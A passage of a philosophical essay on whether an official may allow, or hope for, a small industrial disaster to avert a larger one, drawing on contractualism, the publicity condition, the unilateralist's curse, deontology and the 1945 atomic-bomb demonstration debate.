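Even when everyone's prospects do improve, the argument may justify too much. Harris, in *The Survival Lottery*, imagines that surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Two patients, Y and Z, are dying because one needs a heart and the other needs lungs, and one healthy person's organs could save them both. Y and Z propose giving everyone a number. Whenever a transplant could save two or more people and no organs are available, a computer would pick a healthy person at random, and doctors would kill that person for the organs. Fewer people would die early, so everyone's chance of reaching old age might go up.

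Harris has Y and Z answer the obvious objections. Some people say they would live in terror, but Y and Z reply that the chance of being picked might be smaller than the chance of being killed on the roads. When people object that doctors mustn't kill the innocent, Y and Z reply that they are innocent too. Harris thinks the right of self-defence is the most promising objection, though he finds it paradoxical to use it against a scheme that would make each person safer. He also worries that unscrupulous programmers could misuse the computer. He leaves open whether anything except a strong feeling counts against the lottery.

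Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, argues that a survival lottery would be fair if people joined voluntarily and knew what they were joining. But he objects that it would make people careless about their health. A glutton who ruined his heart could get a new one from somebody who had eaten sensibly, so the community's health would decline and the lottery might lose more lives than it saved.

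The official's plan has a worse version of this fault. Companies are building the dangerous new plants and legislators are refusing to control them, but the accident meant to change the legislators' minds would harm people at the old plants. If legislators could rely on accidents elsewhere as a signal to act, they would have even less reason to act early.

She could try Singer's remedy by telling the workers about the gap and letting them choose. A few might stay for higher pay, but most would presumably ask for the shut-offs, which cost little. The neighbours' children couldn't choose. Her claim that people would have agreed beforehand doesn't replace asking them, just as a surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient without asking, even if a sensible person would agree.

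### Frick's test

In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick tries to show why we may accept some risks in advance without having to accept schemes like the lottery. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person may object to a principle only because of how it affects her, and different people's objections can't be added together. A million people's headaches therefore can't outweigh one person's death. But Scanlon's followers disagree about whether a person's objection should depend on the chances a principle gives her or on what eventually happens to her.

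*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If we judge by outcomes, a child who dies has a stronger objection than any child with a paralysed leg, so we must choose the first vaccine and disable a million children. Critics say that the same reasoning would forbid aviation and bridge building, because both are bound to kill somebody eventually.

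Frick would choose the second vaccine. If there were only one child, we would choose it for her sake. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) assigns a value of 10 to a healthy life, 8 to a life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death, which makes the first vaccine worth 8 to the child and the second 9.99. The second vaccine is also the better choice for each of the million children, so whatever happens we can tell every family that we did what was best for their child when we had to choose. Scanlon originally judged principles by their outcomes but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

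Scanlon originally worried about a rule that picks a few people by lot for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Judging the rule by people's prospects seems to permit it, because each person's chance of being picked would be tiny and everyone might benefit from the research. Frick answers with a decomposition test. If a policy consists of several voluntary acts, we must be able to justify each act to every person at the time someone performs it. Drawing the lots might pass, but experimenting on a woman who has been picked and refuses doesn't, because her earlier low odds can no longer justify it to her. The same test seems to rule out killing the person whose number comes up in Harris's lottery. Vaccination involves no such later act, because nobody has to do anything more to the unlucky children after the injections.

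A policy of tolerating small disasters has several stages. A legislature decides how many inspectors to hire. An inspector finds that certain plants have no shut-offs. An official leaves the order unsigned, and can change her mind at any time in the next five years. When an accident begins, someone must decide whether to raise the alarm.

A society may accept a general level of danger in advance, so hiring few inspectors could pass the test if everyone shared the risk and the savings. But officials must deal with the dangers they find. Once the report is on her desk, the official can't justify inaction to a worker whose chance of dying will rise by 4.8 percentage points. Even if the harm depended on the wind, she could no longer justify inaction once she could see which town the smoke was heading for and could still warn the people there. Letting an instructive disaster happen therefore belongs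 in the same category as the experiments if it means ignoring a known danger to people one could still protect.

The test can rule out a policy because of its last step, even if the policy is in everyone's interest beforehand. This is a drawback because that interest was the reason for judging policies by people's prospects.

Frick also admits that prospects aren't all that matters. In a case that Rüger discusses, a miner called Jones is trapped, and the money for rescuing him could instead lower a hundred other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Frick would rescue Jones, since nobody else has as much at stake, although the safety work would save two lives on average. If there were a thousand other miners, the safety work would save about twenty. Frick thinks his own view then "goes too far" and that we should also consider the total loss of life.

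The official could point out that 550 is much more than twenty, but she would then be adding up lives again, which she had promised her defence would not do.

### Victims nobody can name

Critics of ex ante views object that they give too much weight to our ignorance of who will be harmed. Sophia Reibetanz imagines a field where a hundred labourers are about to start work and one of them is certain to step on a mine. You could remove the mine, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. An ex ante view discounts each labourer's objection by his 1 per cent chance of being hurt, which makes it weaker than yours, so you may leave the mine where it is. Reibetanz thinks this is wrong because somebody will certainly be injured, and not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount his objection.

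In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will crack and leave each hostage slightly disfigured. If we can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the weak box, a contractualist must spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one and is better off, in expectation, if the villain shoots at it. Frick's view therefore seems to imply that we should let the person inside die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make such a difference.

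An official could exploit this by telling her inspectors not to record which plants lack shut-offs. Frick would not excuse her, because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would require more than anyone could reasonably expect of us, and she would only have to read the report.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes that a victim whose fate is already fixed has a full objection even if nobody knows who the victim is. In an example he takes from Michael Otsuka, a government can stop a plague by releasing one of two hazards. One will cost a man in Florida his leg. The other will drift over forty million Californians and kill the only one with a certain genetic predisposition. That person's risk is 100 per cent, even though nobody can tell who it is. If a truly random wheel picked the victim instead, Steuwer would allow the release over California. On his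 view, an official deciding whether to allow a smaller disaster would need to know what kind of accident to expect. If a cracked pipe is bound to poison the family in the house beside it, they can already object to certain death. If the deaths depend on a mistake that may not happen, each worker at risk has a weaker objection.

Suikkanen would count both the harm people suffer and the risks they have faced. He borrows a case in which Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. Even though the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain. By the same reasoning, the workers would have a complaint against the official even if five years passed without an accident.

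This doesn't mean workers should have a veto over every risk. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles are in effect ways of adding up harms, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to everyday risks. James Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* suggests using his Aim Consistency Principle to separate acceptable risks from others. The test is which aims an action is consistent with, whatever the agent really intends. An airline that takes proper precautions acts consistently with the aim of getting every passenger home. Leaving a cheap safety order unsigned seems inconsistent with the aim of keeping every worker alive. This criticism doesn't depend on what the official intends, so even people who think intentions can't make an act wrong could accept it.

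### A policy that has to stay secret

Suppose the agency leaves some known faults alone so that accidents will persuade the legislature to regulate the new plants. This policy could work only if hardly anybody knew about it. If the agency announced it, workers would resign or sue, and legislators would blame the agency for the next accident.

Many philosophers think the agency's need for secrecy is enough to condemn its plan. According to the publicity condition, a policy is justified only if it could survive being generally known. The condition fits contractualism well, since people can't accept or reject a principle that is hidden from them. It still permits some secrets. Police keep their patrol routes secret, for example, but they can openly say so and explain why. The agency couldn't give its reason without ruining its plan.

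Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued instead that if only consequences matter, an act that would do harm if done openly may be right if done in secret. He thought that telling people this could also do harm, so in a textbook passage reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* (2006), he concluded that the opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

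Sidgwick held that we should sometimes do in secret what we shouldn't do openly or recommend in public. Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick's view, which they think follows from consequentialism, though they acknowledge that it conflicts with how Kant, Rawls and Scanlon understood morality. Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality*, observes that standard consequentialism judges teaching and blaming by their consequences, as it does any other act. Such a consequentialist could consistently let a smaller disaster happen because it might avert a larger one, and publicly condemn anyone else who did the same.

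That may be consistent, but it helps the official only if she can keep her secret. Her inspectors wrote the report and her engineers calculated the odds, and after a hundred deaths investigators would ask who had known. On her figures, an accident saves a net 1,100 lives on average. If people found out what she had done, the chance of reform might fall from 20 per cent to 5, and the accident would then cause a net loss of 1,150 lives on average, even if the risk of a backfire did not increase. On these numbers, the plan does more harm than good if the chance of discovery is above 49 per cent.

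If people discovered that officials had seen the accident coming and allowed it, they might also draw a different lesson from it. Instead of blaming the technology and coming to fear the new plants, they could reasonably blame the officials and decide that the technology was safe enough when run by honest people. The agency would then find it much harder to persuade anyone that the new plants were dangerous, even if it was right.

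Distrust of this kind can itself cause deaths. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that news of the Tuskegee study led Black men to avoid doctors, which shortened their life expectancy at 45 by up to a year and a half, even though most of them had no connection to the study.

A legislature could meet the publicity condition by debating the matter openly and voting not to require shut-offs at old plants. The workers would then know about the decision and could leave, protest or vote against the members responsible. If the risk stayed at 5 per cent, it would still be unfair to them, but the people imposing it would have to answer for it. The official's legislature has refused to regulate the new plants, but it hasn't voted to leave the old ones unsafe.

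### Twenty people with the same idea

Other people could reason as the official does. Suppose that 20 officials at different agencies could each let an accident happen, and that it would in fact do more harm than good. All of them consider the question honestly, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the accident worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them lets it happen is

**1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64**

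where p is each official's chance of making the mistake and N is the number of officials. Each is 95 per cent reliable, and there is still about a 64 per cent chance that the accident goes ahead.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain that when any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever has the most favourable estimate, however wise the average member is. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value. Random errors are enough to cause this, even if nobody is selfish or biased. If the 20 officials all relied on the same flawed forecast, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one of them went ahead would be lower than 64 per cent.

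One of their historical examples also involves fear of a larger disaster. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell no one, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared a German atomic bomb and told colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

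Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, for instance by sharing their evidence or deferring to the group. Someone who can't consult the others should imagine that she is the only one in favour, and ask what that implies about her estimate. In one version of their model, four people who can't consult each other should act only if they estimate the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero. The official's estimate of the benefit is positive only if the chance of reform is above about 13 per cent, and she has guessed 20 per cent. If every other agency has signed its safety orders, she should suspect that her guess is more likely to be wrong than theirs.

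*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disagrees with the advice to conform, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit the historical record doesn't clearly support it. People who defied their group to expose a danger have often done a great deal of good.

If all 20 people know about the same gap, any of them could close it or telephone a newspaper, so the accident will happen only if everyone keeps quiet. Bostrom and colleagues also apply their principle to such cases, where one person can spoil the others' plan. Taken literally, it would discourage an inspector from warning the workers if his 19 colleagues thought an accident would be for the best. But the principle is a way of correcting errors about the common good, and it gives the group no right to decide. The workers are entitled to the warning even if 19 of the 20 inspectors want to withhold it.

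### People whom a disaster would prove right

The 5 per cent figure is based on the assumption that nobody has anything to gain from the mistake. But the official has told the legislature three times that it is wrong, and after an accident she would be the one who had warned them. Her agency would probably get more money and wider powers. Researchers whose predictions people had mocked would be taken seriously, campaigners would get donations, and the makers of shut-offs would get orders.

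These people may be sincere, but someone who has spent years saying that only a disaster will make people see the danger will find it easier to believe that the chance of reform is 20 per cent than that it is 10 per cent. If interests like these raised each official's chance of error from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 20 let the accident happen would rise from 64 to 88 per cent.

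Handing the decision to her opponents wouldn't remove the problem, because they have interests of their own. The operators save money while the order stays unsigned, and the legislators who voted against her would rather not hear that they were mistaken. The workers also have an interest, but theirs is in staying alive, which the agency exists to protect.

Judges with a stake in a case normally step aside. The official could likewise pass the file to a deputy who has never taken a position on the new plants. The deputy would find an inexpensive safety order and a report that about a hundred people might die without it, and would have no reason to refuse to sign.

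## Whether it is wrong to hope for a disaster

Suppose the official signs the order and asks the legislature for a fourth vote. She then catches herself wishing that one of the old plants would blow up before the shut-offs arrive. Her wish puts nobody in danger and needs nobody's permission, so most of the objections to leaving the gap open don't apply. Anyone who thinks she shouldn't have the wish must object to the attitude itself, or to what it may lead her to do.

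### What hoping involves

On the standard analysis, which R. S. Downie and J. P. Day set out in the 1960s, a person hopes for something if she wants it and believes it is possible but not certain. The official meets both conditions while the thought lasts. It would be harsh to blame her for that, since people often don't choose their wishes.

Several philosophers think hope takes more than this. In *How We Hope* (2014), Adrienne Martin describes two cancer patients who join an early drug trial. Both want to be cured and know that the drug has less than a 1 per cent chance of curing them. One joins mainly to help future patients, while the other joins because she might be cured and seems to hope for it far more. Martin explains the difference by proposing that people who hope treat even a small chance as reason enough to plan around it, daydream about it and take comfort in it. Luc Bovens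 had argued in 1999 that hoping includes picturing the thing one wants.

By this fuller standard, the official hopes for an accident only if she goes on to rehearse her speech to the legislature and feels better for it, which is partly within her control. Planning for an accident doesn't by itself amount to hoping for one. Hospitals plan for train crashes, and nobody supposes that their staff want one.

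### Predicting, ranking, hoping and being glad

The official could have four attitudes towards an accident, and people often confuse them. She could predict that only a disaster will make the legislature act. She could prefer a small, early disaster to a large, late one, if one must happen. She could hope outright that the small one happens. She could also be glad, afterwards, that it happened.

She can make a prediction without wanting anything to happen. Almost everybody shares the conditional preference, because it only compares a hundred deaths with 300,000. To hope for the accident outright, she has to compare it with what would probably happen without it. Suppose that if the old plants stay safe, there is a 10 per cent chance of the larger disaster and a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies. If an accident happens, a hundred people die for certain, and on the invented figures for reform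 and backfire, the chance of the larger disaster falls to 9.6 per cent. That saves a net 1,100 lives on average, but someone could be quite sure that a hundred deaths are better than 300,000 and still decline to wish for the accident.

The company head in Russell's story made a prediction and stated a conditional preference. He is one of the few people whose decisions affect whether a disaster has to happen, so his preference is harmless only if he is also trying to prevent both disasters.

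### The "new Pearl Harbor"

When people publicly predict that a disaster would speed up a change they want, others may think they are hoping for the disaster. In September 2000 the Project for the New American Century, a think tank that wanted the United States to remain the dominant military power, published a report called *Rebuilding America's Defenses*. It recommended that the armed forces switch to new technologies over several decades. It said the change would probably be slow "absent some catastrophic and catalyzing event – like a new Pearl Harbor".

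The September 11 attacks came a year later. By then, several people connected with the think tank held senior posts in the Bush administration, including Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz at the Pentagon. The sentence became famous among people who suspected the government of allowing the attacks or helping to carry them out. David Ray Griffin, one of the best known, called his 2004 book *The New Pearl Harbor*.

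In context, the sentence is a forecast. It appears in a discussion of why change would take a long time, and the report then discusses how domestic politics and industrial policy would affect the pace. It doesn't recommend a catastrophe or express a wish for one. Suspicious readers infer that the report's contributors wanted a catastrophe because they wanted the armed forces to change quickly and thought only a catastrophe would make that happen.

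Someone can want an outcome, and know that it will come only through a disaster, without hoping for the disaster. A patient waiting for a heart transplant wants to live and knows that she will get a heart only if somebody else dies, but she need not hope for a fatal car crash. She may hope only that, if someone dies, the heart goes to her, and she would be delighted if a surgeon offered her an artificial one instead.

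The sentence is very weak evidence of what the contributors wanted. Still, people naturally make the inference about strangers, because a stranger's words are all they have to go on. Someone who says today that only a disaster will get AI regulated can expect the same suspicion if a disaster happens, especially if they work for the company that caused it.

### Love in proportion

There is a serious argument for hoping outright that the accident happens. If the official's figures are right, it would lower the expected number of deaths. Someone who cares equally about everyone at risk therefore seems to have a reason to want it, and someone who doesn't want it may be giving too much weight to the victims she can easily picture and too little to the larger number who could die otherwise.

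Thomas Hurka's *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) makes this argument more exact. Hurka holds that it is good to love what is good and to hate what is evil, and bad to love what is evil. By "love" he means wanting a thing, pursuing it or taking pleasure in it. He adds that our attitudes should be in proportion to the value of their objects, so if one evil is twice as great as another, we should hate it about twice as much. A man who minds a scratch on his own finger more than a stranger's death is right to hate both, but he hates them in badly wrong proportion.

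Hoping for the accident need not involve loving anything evil, because the official can hate the deaths at the old plants and want the accident only for its effect on the legislature. On her figures, an accident would save about twelve lives for each one it took, so if her feelings were in proportion, she would welcome the fall in risk about twelve times as strongly as she regretted the deaths, but she would still regret them. A campaigner who thinks eagerly about the vote and hardly at all about the people who would burn fails Hurka's test even if his figures are correct. So does a forecaster who wants to be proved right and would therefore be disappointed if the legislature passed the rules without an accident.

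Hurka's principle also counts against the hope, since an accident isn't the best thing she could want. She can act only on the options she has, but on the standard analysis she can hope for anything possible. Legislators could read her report and change their minds, or the companies could abandon the new plants because they cost too much. Either would be better than an accident, so it is hard to see why someone with well-proportioned feelings would hope instead for an accident that kills a hundred people. She might say that the alternatives are too unlikely. But she wants an accident that prevents the larger disaster, and on her own figures that is very unlikely too.

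The argument from numbers supports preferring the smaller disaster more clearly than it supports hoping for it. Someone forced to choose between a world with the smaller disaster and one without it could choose the first without being callous, if her figures were sound, but that wouldn't give her a reason to daydream about the disaster.

### Wanting what one may not do

In the case so far, nobody planned the accident. Now suppose that the official hasn't yet signed the order, and a colleague who knows about the gap hopes she never will, even though he thinks it would be wrong of her not to sign. Is his hope consistent with that belief?

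This question divides deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome. In a case from Dougherty (2013), the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. Deontologists say you mustn't. A common explanation is that each of us has a special responsibility for our own conduct, which seems to leave a bystander free to want you to kill the third stranger.

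In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Richard Yetter Chappell, a consequentialist, mocks a bystander who wants someone else to do what they both would be wrong to do. A man on a footbridge could save five people by pushing a stranger into the path of a runaway trolley, and a deontologist nearby shouts at him to push. The man tells him to do it himself. The deontologist replies that it would be wrong for him to kill. He admits that it would be wrong for the other man too, but says that this is no concern of his.

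Kieran Setiya avoids this problem in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018) by arguing that if you shouldn't harm one person to benefit others, you shouldn't want anyone else to do it either. He appeals to the order of events in a passage that Chappell quotes in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017). Once five people are going to die unless someone kills a sixth, he argues, "the damage has been done", and killing the sixth only makes things worse. If this reasoning also applies to letting people die as a means, the colleague should want the official to sign.

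Chappell objects that saving five lives is surely some improvement. If someone saved them without hurting anybody, everyone would agree things had gone much better. For the killing to make things worse overall, it has to be bad enough to outweigh the five lives saved, and even worse if it saves ten. He finds it absurd that a killing should be worse the more people it saves.

Setiya replied in the comments that this sounds absurd only if we assume that the badness of an outcome depends in some simple way on the badness of its parts. If we ask instead what we should prefer, he thinks the answers are as plausible as the prohibitions they come from. In *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, Cox and Hammerton (2021) object instead that his account fails to capture some features of the prohibitions deontologists believe in.

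Chappell's later paper, *Preference and Prevention*, tries to refute Setiya's kind of view with a proof, which he summarises in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*. The proof compares four outcomes. In Five Killings, five murderers succeed because nobody stops them. In One Killing to Prevent Five, someone wrongly kills an innocent person and thereby saves the five. In Failed Prevention, he kills the innocent person but the five die anyway. Six Killings is simply six murders. The steps, slightly simplified, are these:

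1. If we should want people to obey the rule against killing, Five Killings is preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five.
2. One Killing to Prevent Five is preferable to Failed Prevention by more than the badness of one murder. The innocent person is dead in both, and five others live only in the first.
3. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings.
4. Therefore Five Killings is preferable to Six Killings by more than the badness of one murder.

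But the difference between Five Killings and Six Killings is exactly one murder, so the steps can't all be true. Denying the second step means not caring very much whether the five live once the innocent person is dead, which seems heartless. Denying the third means holding that killing someone for the sake of others is much worse than an ordinary murder. With five lives at stake, it would have to be at least as bad as five ordinary murders. A deontologist who thinks that using people is a uniquely serious wrong might accept this for five lives, but would find it harder to accept for five thousand.

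The remaining option for a deontologist is what Chappell calls quiet deontology, the view that the rule against killing applies to the person deciding whether to kill but gives nobody else a reason to want her to obey it. According to *Deontologists shouldn't vote*, nearly all the deontologists who have sent Chappell comments on his paper chose this view, and one journal rejected the paper because its referees thought everybody already held it.

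Quiet deontology also has problems. It implies that a perfectly informed spectator who wished everyone well would sometimes be sorry to see people do the right thing. In *Preferring to Act Wrongly* (2021), Chappell adds that the view makes the rule unimportant. A dieter who thinks that, all things considered, it would be better to eat the cake should probably give up the diet, and Chappell says that someone who really prefers the killing should likewise give up the rule.

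Some deontologists accept that it can be right to prefer an outcome that it would be wrong to bring about. Howard Nye, David Plunkett and John Ku argue that we should hope to break the rule against killing when that would save more lives, and that it would be "monstrously narcissistic" to care more about acting correctly than about those lives. Christopher Howard explains this by arguing that the reason not to kill someone comes from that person's value, whereas our preferences concern whole outcomes.

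Howard's explanation suits the official's job. She has a duty to protect the workers, and she can do so while regretting that other people may be harmed as a result.

If quiet deontology is right, the colleague may hope she leaves the order unsigned, provided the figures are sound. Chappell also concludes that quiet deontologists should stop getting in the way. In his example, onlookers vote on whether a robot should push a man in front of a trolley to save five people, and he says the deontologists should abstain and let the one utilitarian decide. By the same reasoning, the colleague should keep quiet about the gap. But a reader of Chappell's blog suggested there may also be a rule against letting people die as a means. If so, the colleague has to warn the workers, even if he is sorry he found out in time.

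An accident that nobody arranges is easier to prefer than a killing. Another reader imagined six murderers who kill for fun. If the sixth succeeded, he would accidentally stop the other five. The reader argued that one can prefer that the sixth succeed while wishing above all that all six fail. Chappell agreed that this was intuitive and called it a puzzle for the view that bystanders should want people to obey the rule. Like the sixth murderer, a careless operator at an old plant isn't sacrificing anyone for the greater good. So someone who would be appalled if the official left the gap open could still prefer, on balance, that an accident happen despite her precautions.

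### Callousness and windows of opportunity

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has often heard people on her side say they can only hope for a warning shot. She says she will never hope for a disaster, because she is trying to prevent disasters. She thinks such hopes are callous, and that dwelling on the good that might come from failure distracts people from their work.

The charge of callousness is fair against only some of the people who hope for a smaller disaster. A researcher who fears human extinction and wishes that something smaller would prevent it may care a great deal about the victims of both. But this kind of hope can easily turn into pleasure at harm that helps one's own side. David Combs and colleagues reported in 2009 that American students who identified strongly with a political party took some pleasure in bad economic news if it would hurt the other party, even though it also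 hurt ordinary people.

Elmore's complaint about distraction holds even if nobody is heartless. People who expect a disaster to convince others may put off the tedious work of persuasion. As she argues, an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, so that work is needed whether or not a disaster comes.

One sympathetic reader suggested that campaigners could avoid the moral discomfort by hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", moments when politicians and the public are unusually attentive for whatever reason. Campaigners could prepare for these moments by keeping policy proposals ready, protecting their credibility and getting to know officials. Elmore agreed with this practical advice.

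Whether hoping for a "window" differs from hoping for a disaster depends on which events the person would welcome. An election, a film or a startling product such as ChatGPT can also open a window. Someone who would welcome any of these as much as a disaster has a different hope from someone who is waiting for people to die. But a campaigner who can imagine only a disaster opening the window is still hoping for a disaster.

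Someone who thinks a small disaster might avert a larger one might use Kamm's distinction to say that he wants the attention the small disaster would bring, but not the disaster itself. That is believable if he is also working to prevent it. If he is disappointed to hear that a new safeguard has made disasters less likely, he wants the disaster too.

### Whether wanting it weakens prevention

Hoping for a disaster is dangerous, even when understandable, if it makes people worse at preventing one. The closest evidence is about people who stand to gain from a failure, and most of it concerns incentives, which are easier to observe than hopes.

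In American basketball, teams that finish badly get an advantage in choosing new players for the following season. Beck Taylor and Justin Trogdon (2002) compared three seasons with different rules and found that teams that could no longer reach the play-offs lost more often than expected when losing improved their chance of a good pick. The effect disappeared in the season when every team outside the play-offs had the same chance of the first pick. The players may have tried as hard as ever, since managers can lose games by resting their best players. Safety agencies can also reduce their efforts without anybody deciding to fail, for example by moving good inspectors elsewhere.

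Wanting a result also changes how people read evidence. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave people the same documents from a lawsuit and asked them to predict what the judge would award. Those playing the injured person predicted more than those playing the defendant, and the gap was much larger if they knew their role before reading the documents. An official who hopes for an accident may likewise read an ambiguous inspection report as reassuring, and sincerely believe there is nothing to fix.

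Before 1933, many leaders of the German Communist Party expected a Nazi government to collapse quickly and drive workers towards them. In 1931 the party supported a referendum, which the Nazis also backed, to bring down the Social Democratic government of Prussia. The referendum failed, but two years later Hitler was in power and was sending Communists to concentration camps. The party adopted this policy partly because Moscow had told it to treat the Social Democrats as its main enemy, but the expectation that a Nazi government would eventually help the Communists made the policy much easier to accept.

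This suggests that the danger of hoping for a disaster grows with a person's power over the outcome. It doesn't show that the official's private wish will affect how she does her job, since many people do their duty against their own wishes. American law on organ donation reflects a similar worry, since the doctor who declares a donor dead may not take part in removing or transplanting the organs. The patient waiting for a heart can hope for whatever she likes, because she has no say in how hard doctors try to save the donor. An official who finds that she is hoping for accidents has one more reason to pass the file to a deputy, and the head of an AI company has a similar reason to let someone else check his safety decisions.

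### Being glad afterwards

Suppose there is an accident despite the new shut-offs, a hundred people die, and the legislature passes the rules. What the official wants can no longer affect whether those people live, so the second step of Chappell's proof applies. Given that the hundred are dead, everybody should prefer that some good come of it, including people who would never have wished for the accident.

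Bereaved families often feel the strongest wish for some good to come from a tragedy. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her thirteen-year-old daughter. She wanted the death to lead to new laws, but nobody would conclude that she was glad of it.

It is harder to say whether someone who is glad of the law must also be glad of the accident. R. Jay Wallace's *The View from Here* (2013) suggests that sometimes she must. Wallace discusses a girl who has a baby at fourteen. She would have been wiser to wait, and a child born later would have had a better start in life. But years afterwards she loves her son and can't wish that he had never existed. Since he wouldn't exist if she had waited, Wallace thinks she can't regret, all things considered, her decision not to wait. In his terms, affirming something unconditionally commits a person to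 affirming whatever had to happen for it to exist.

If the girl had waited, she would have had a different child, but the legislature could have passed the same rules without an accident. So the official can be wholeheartedly glad of the rules and still wish they had passed on the third vote, with the hundred still alive. The Americans whom the 1938 drug law protected can likewise be glad of it and wish it had passed without the deaths of the children poisoned by the elixir. Only someone convinced that the law could not have passed without those deaths has to choose between affirming both and regretting both.

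Wallace's argument is more troubling when applied to people's own existence. A large disaster changes who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born some decades later would never have existed without it. Anyone born in Europe since 1945 probably would not exist without the Second World War. If they are unconditionally glad that they or their children exist, Wallace's view seems to commit them to affirming the war. He accepts conclusions of this kind and thinks they reveal something disturbing about our lives. Others will think that these conclusions count against his view, and that we can be glad our children exist without preferring, even on balance, a history in which tens of millions of people were killed.

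Wallace is clear that being glad afterwards doesn't justify the earlier decision. The girl's love for her son doesn't show that she was right to have a baby at fourteen, and she could sensibly advise her younger sister to wait. Similarly, an official who left a gap open might be unable to regret it if the resulting accident led to the law she wanted, but she would still have been wrong to leave the workers exposed.

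## Getting the warning without the victims

The official hopes for an accident because it would get the legislature's attention. If she could get that attention without anyone dying, she would have little reason to hope for an accident and no excuse for leaving the gap open. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb proposed a warning that would kill no one in the summer of 1945, but their colleagues and superiors rejected it.

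### The dispute of 1945

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the atomic bomb was almost ready. At the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, seven scientists led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, wrote a secret report on how the United States should reveal the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the bomb was revealed unless governments agreed on international control. It estimated that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. The scientists argued that an agreement would require trust, and they thought few countries would trust a government that had built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning.

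They proposed exploding the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." If Japan fought on, the United States might still bomb it, but only with the approval of the other allies and the American public.

Franck and colleagues also wrote that if international control was unlikely, even a harmless demonstration might be a mistake, because it would prove to rivals that the bomb worked and start the arms race sooner.

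Leo Szilard, who had sat on Franck's committee, tried again in July with a petition that 68 members of the laboratory signed. It doesn't mention a demonstration, though people often remember it as a request for one. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused to surrender after seeing the full terms. In a covering letter, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), he said the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He reminded his colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their country's crimes, though protest had been far more dangerous in Germany.

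Teller (1945) declined to sign Szilard's petition. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, he argued that nobody could outlaw any one weapon, so the only hope was to get rid of war itself. That meant convincing everybody that the next war would be fatal, and he thought that for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He added that building the bomb gave scientists no right to decide how to use it, and that the people as a whole should decide once the government had lifted the secrecy.

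These two thoughts are hard to reconcile. If the public learned of the bomb from its use on a city, people would have no say in that first use, and the residents it killed could take no part in any later decision.

Men more powerful than Teller shared his hope. James Conant, the president of Harvard, advised the government on the bomb, and according to Jennet Conant's *From Triumph to Terror*, his main argument for using it in combat was the need to prove its "devastating strength" to the world. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, forwarded Franck's report to Washington with a note saying he doubted that anything short of a military demonstration would persuade countries to make the sacrifices that lasting security required.

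### Why officials rejected a demonstration

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, put the question to the physicists Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. They replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could think of no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war". They did recommend telling the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China about the bomb before it was used, and they said they had no special competence in politics or war.

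The four physicists considered showing the bomb to Japan to obtain a surrender. Franck, as *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) points out, wanted to show it to the allies to prevent an arms race. A demonstration that failed to make Japan surrender could still have prevented an arms race.

In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) gave the official reasons for not demonstrating the bomb first. His advisers thought a demonstration probably wouldn't make Japan surrender, and that announcing a bomb which then failed to explode would badly damage the effort to secure a surrender. The United States also had "no bombs to waste". Some officials feared the Japanese would move American prisoners to the site. Stimson believed the shock of a real attack would save many times more lives, Japanese as well as American, than it took.

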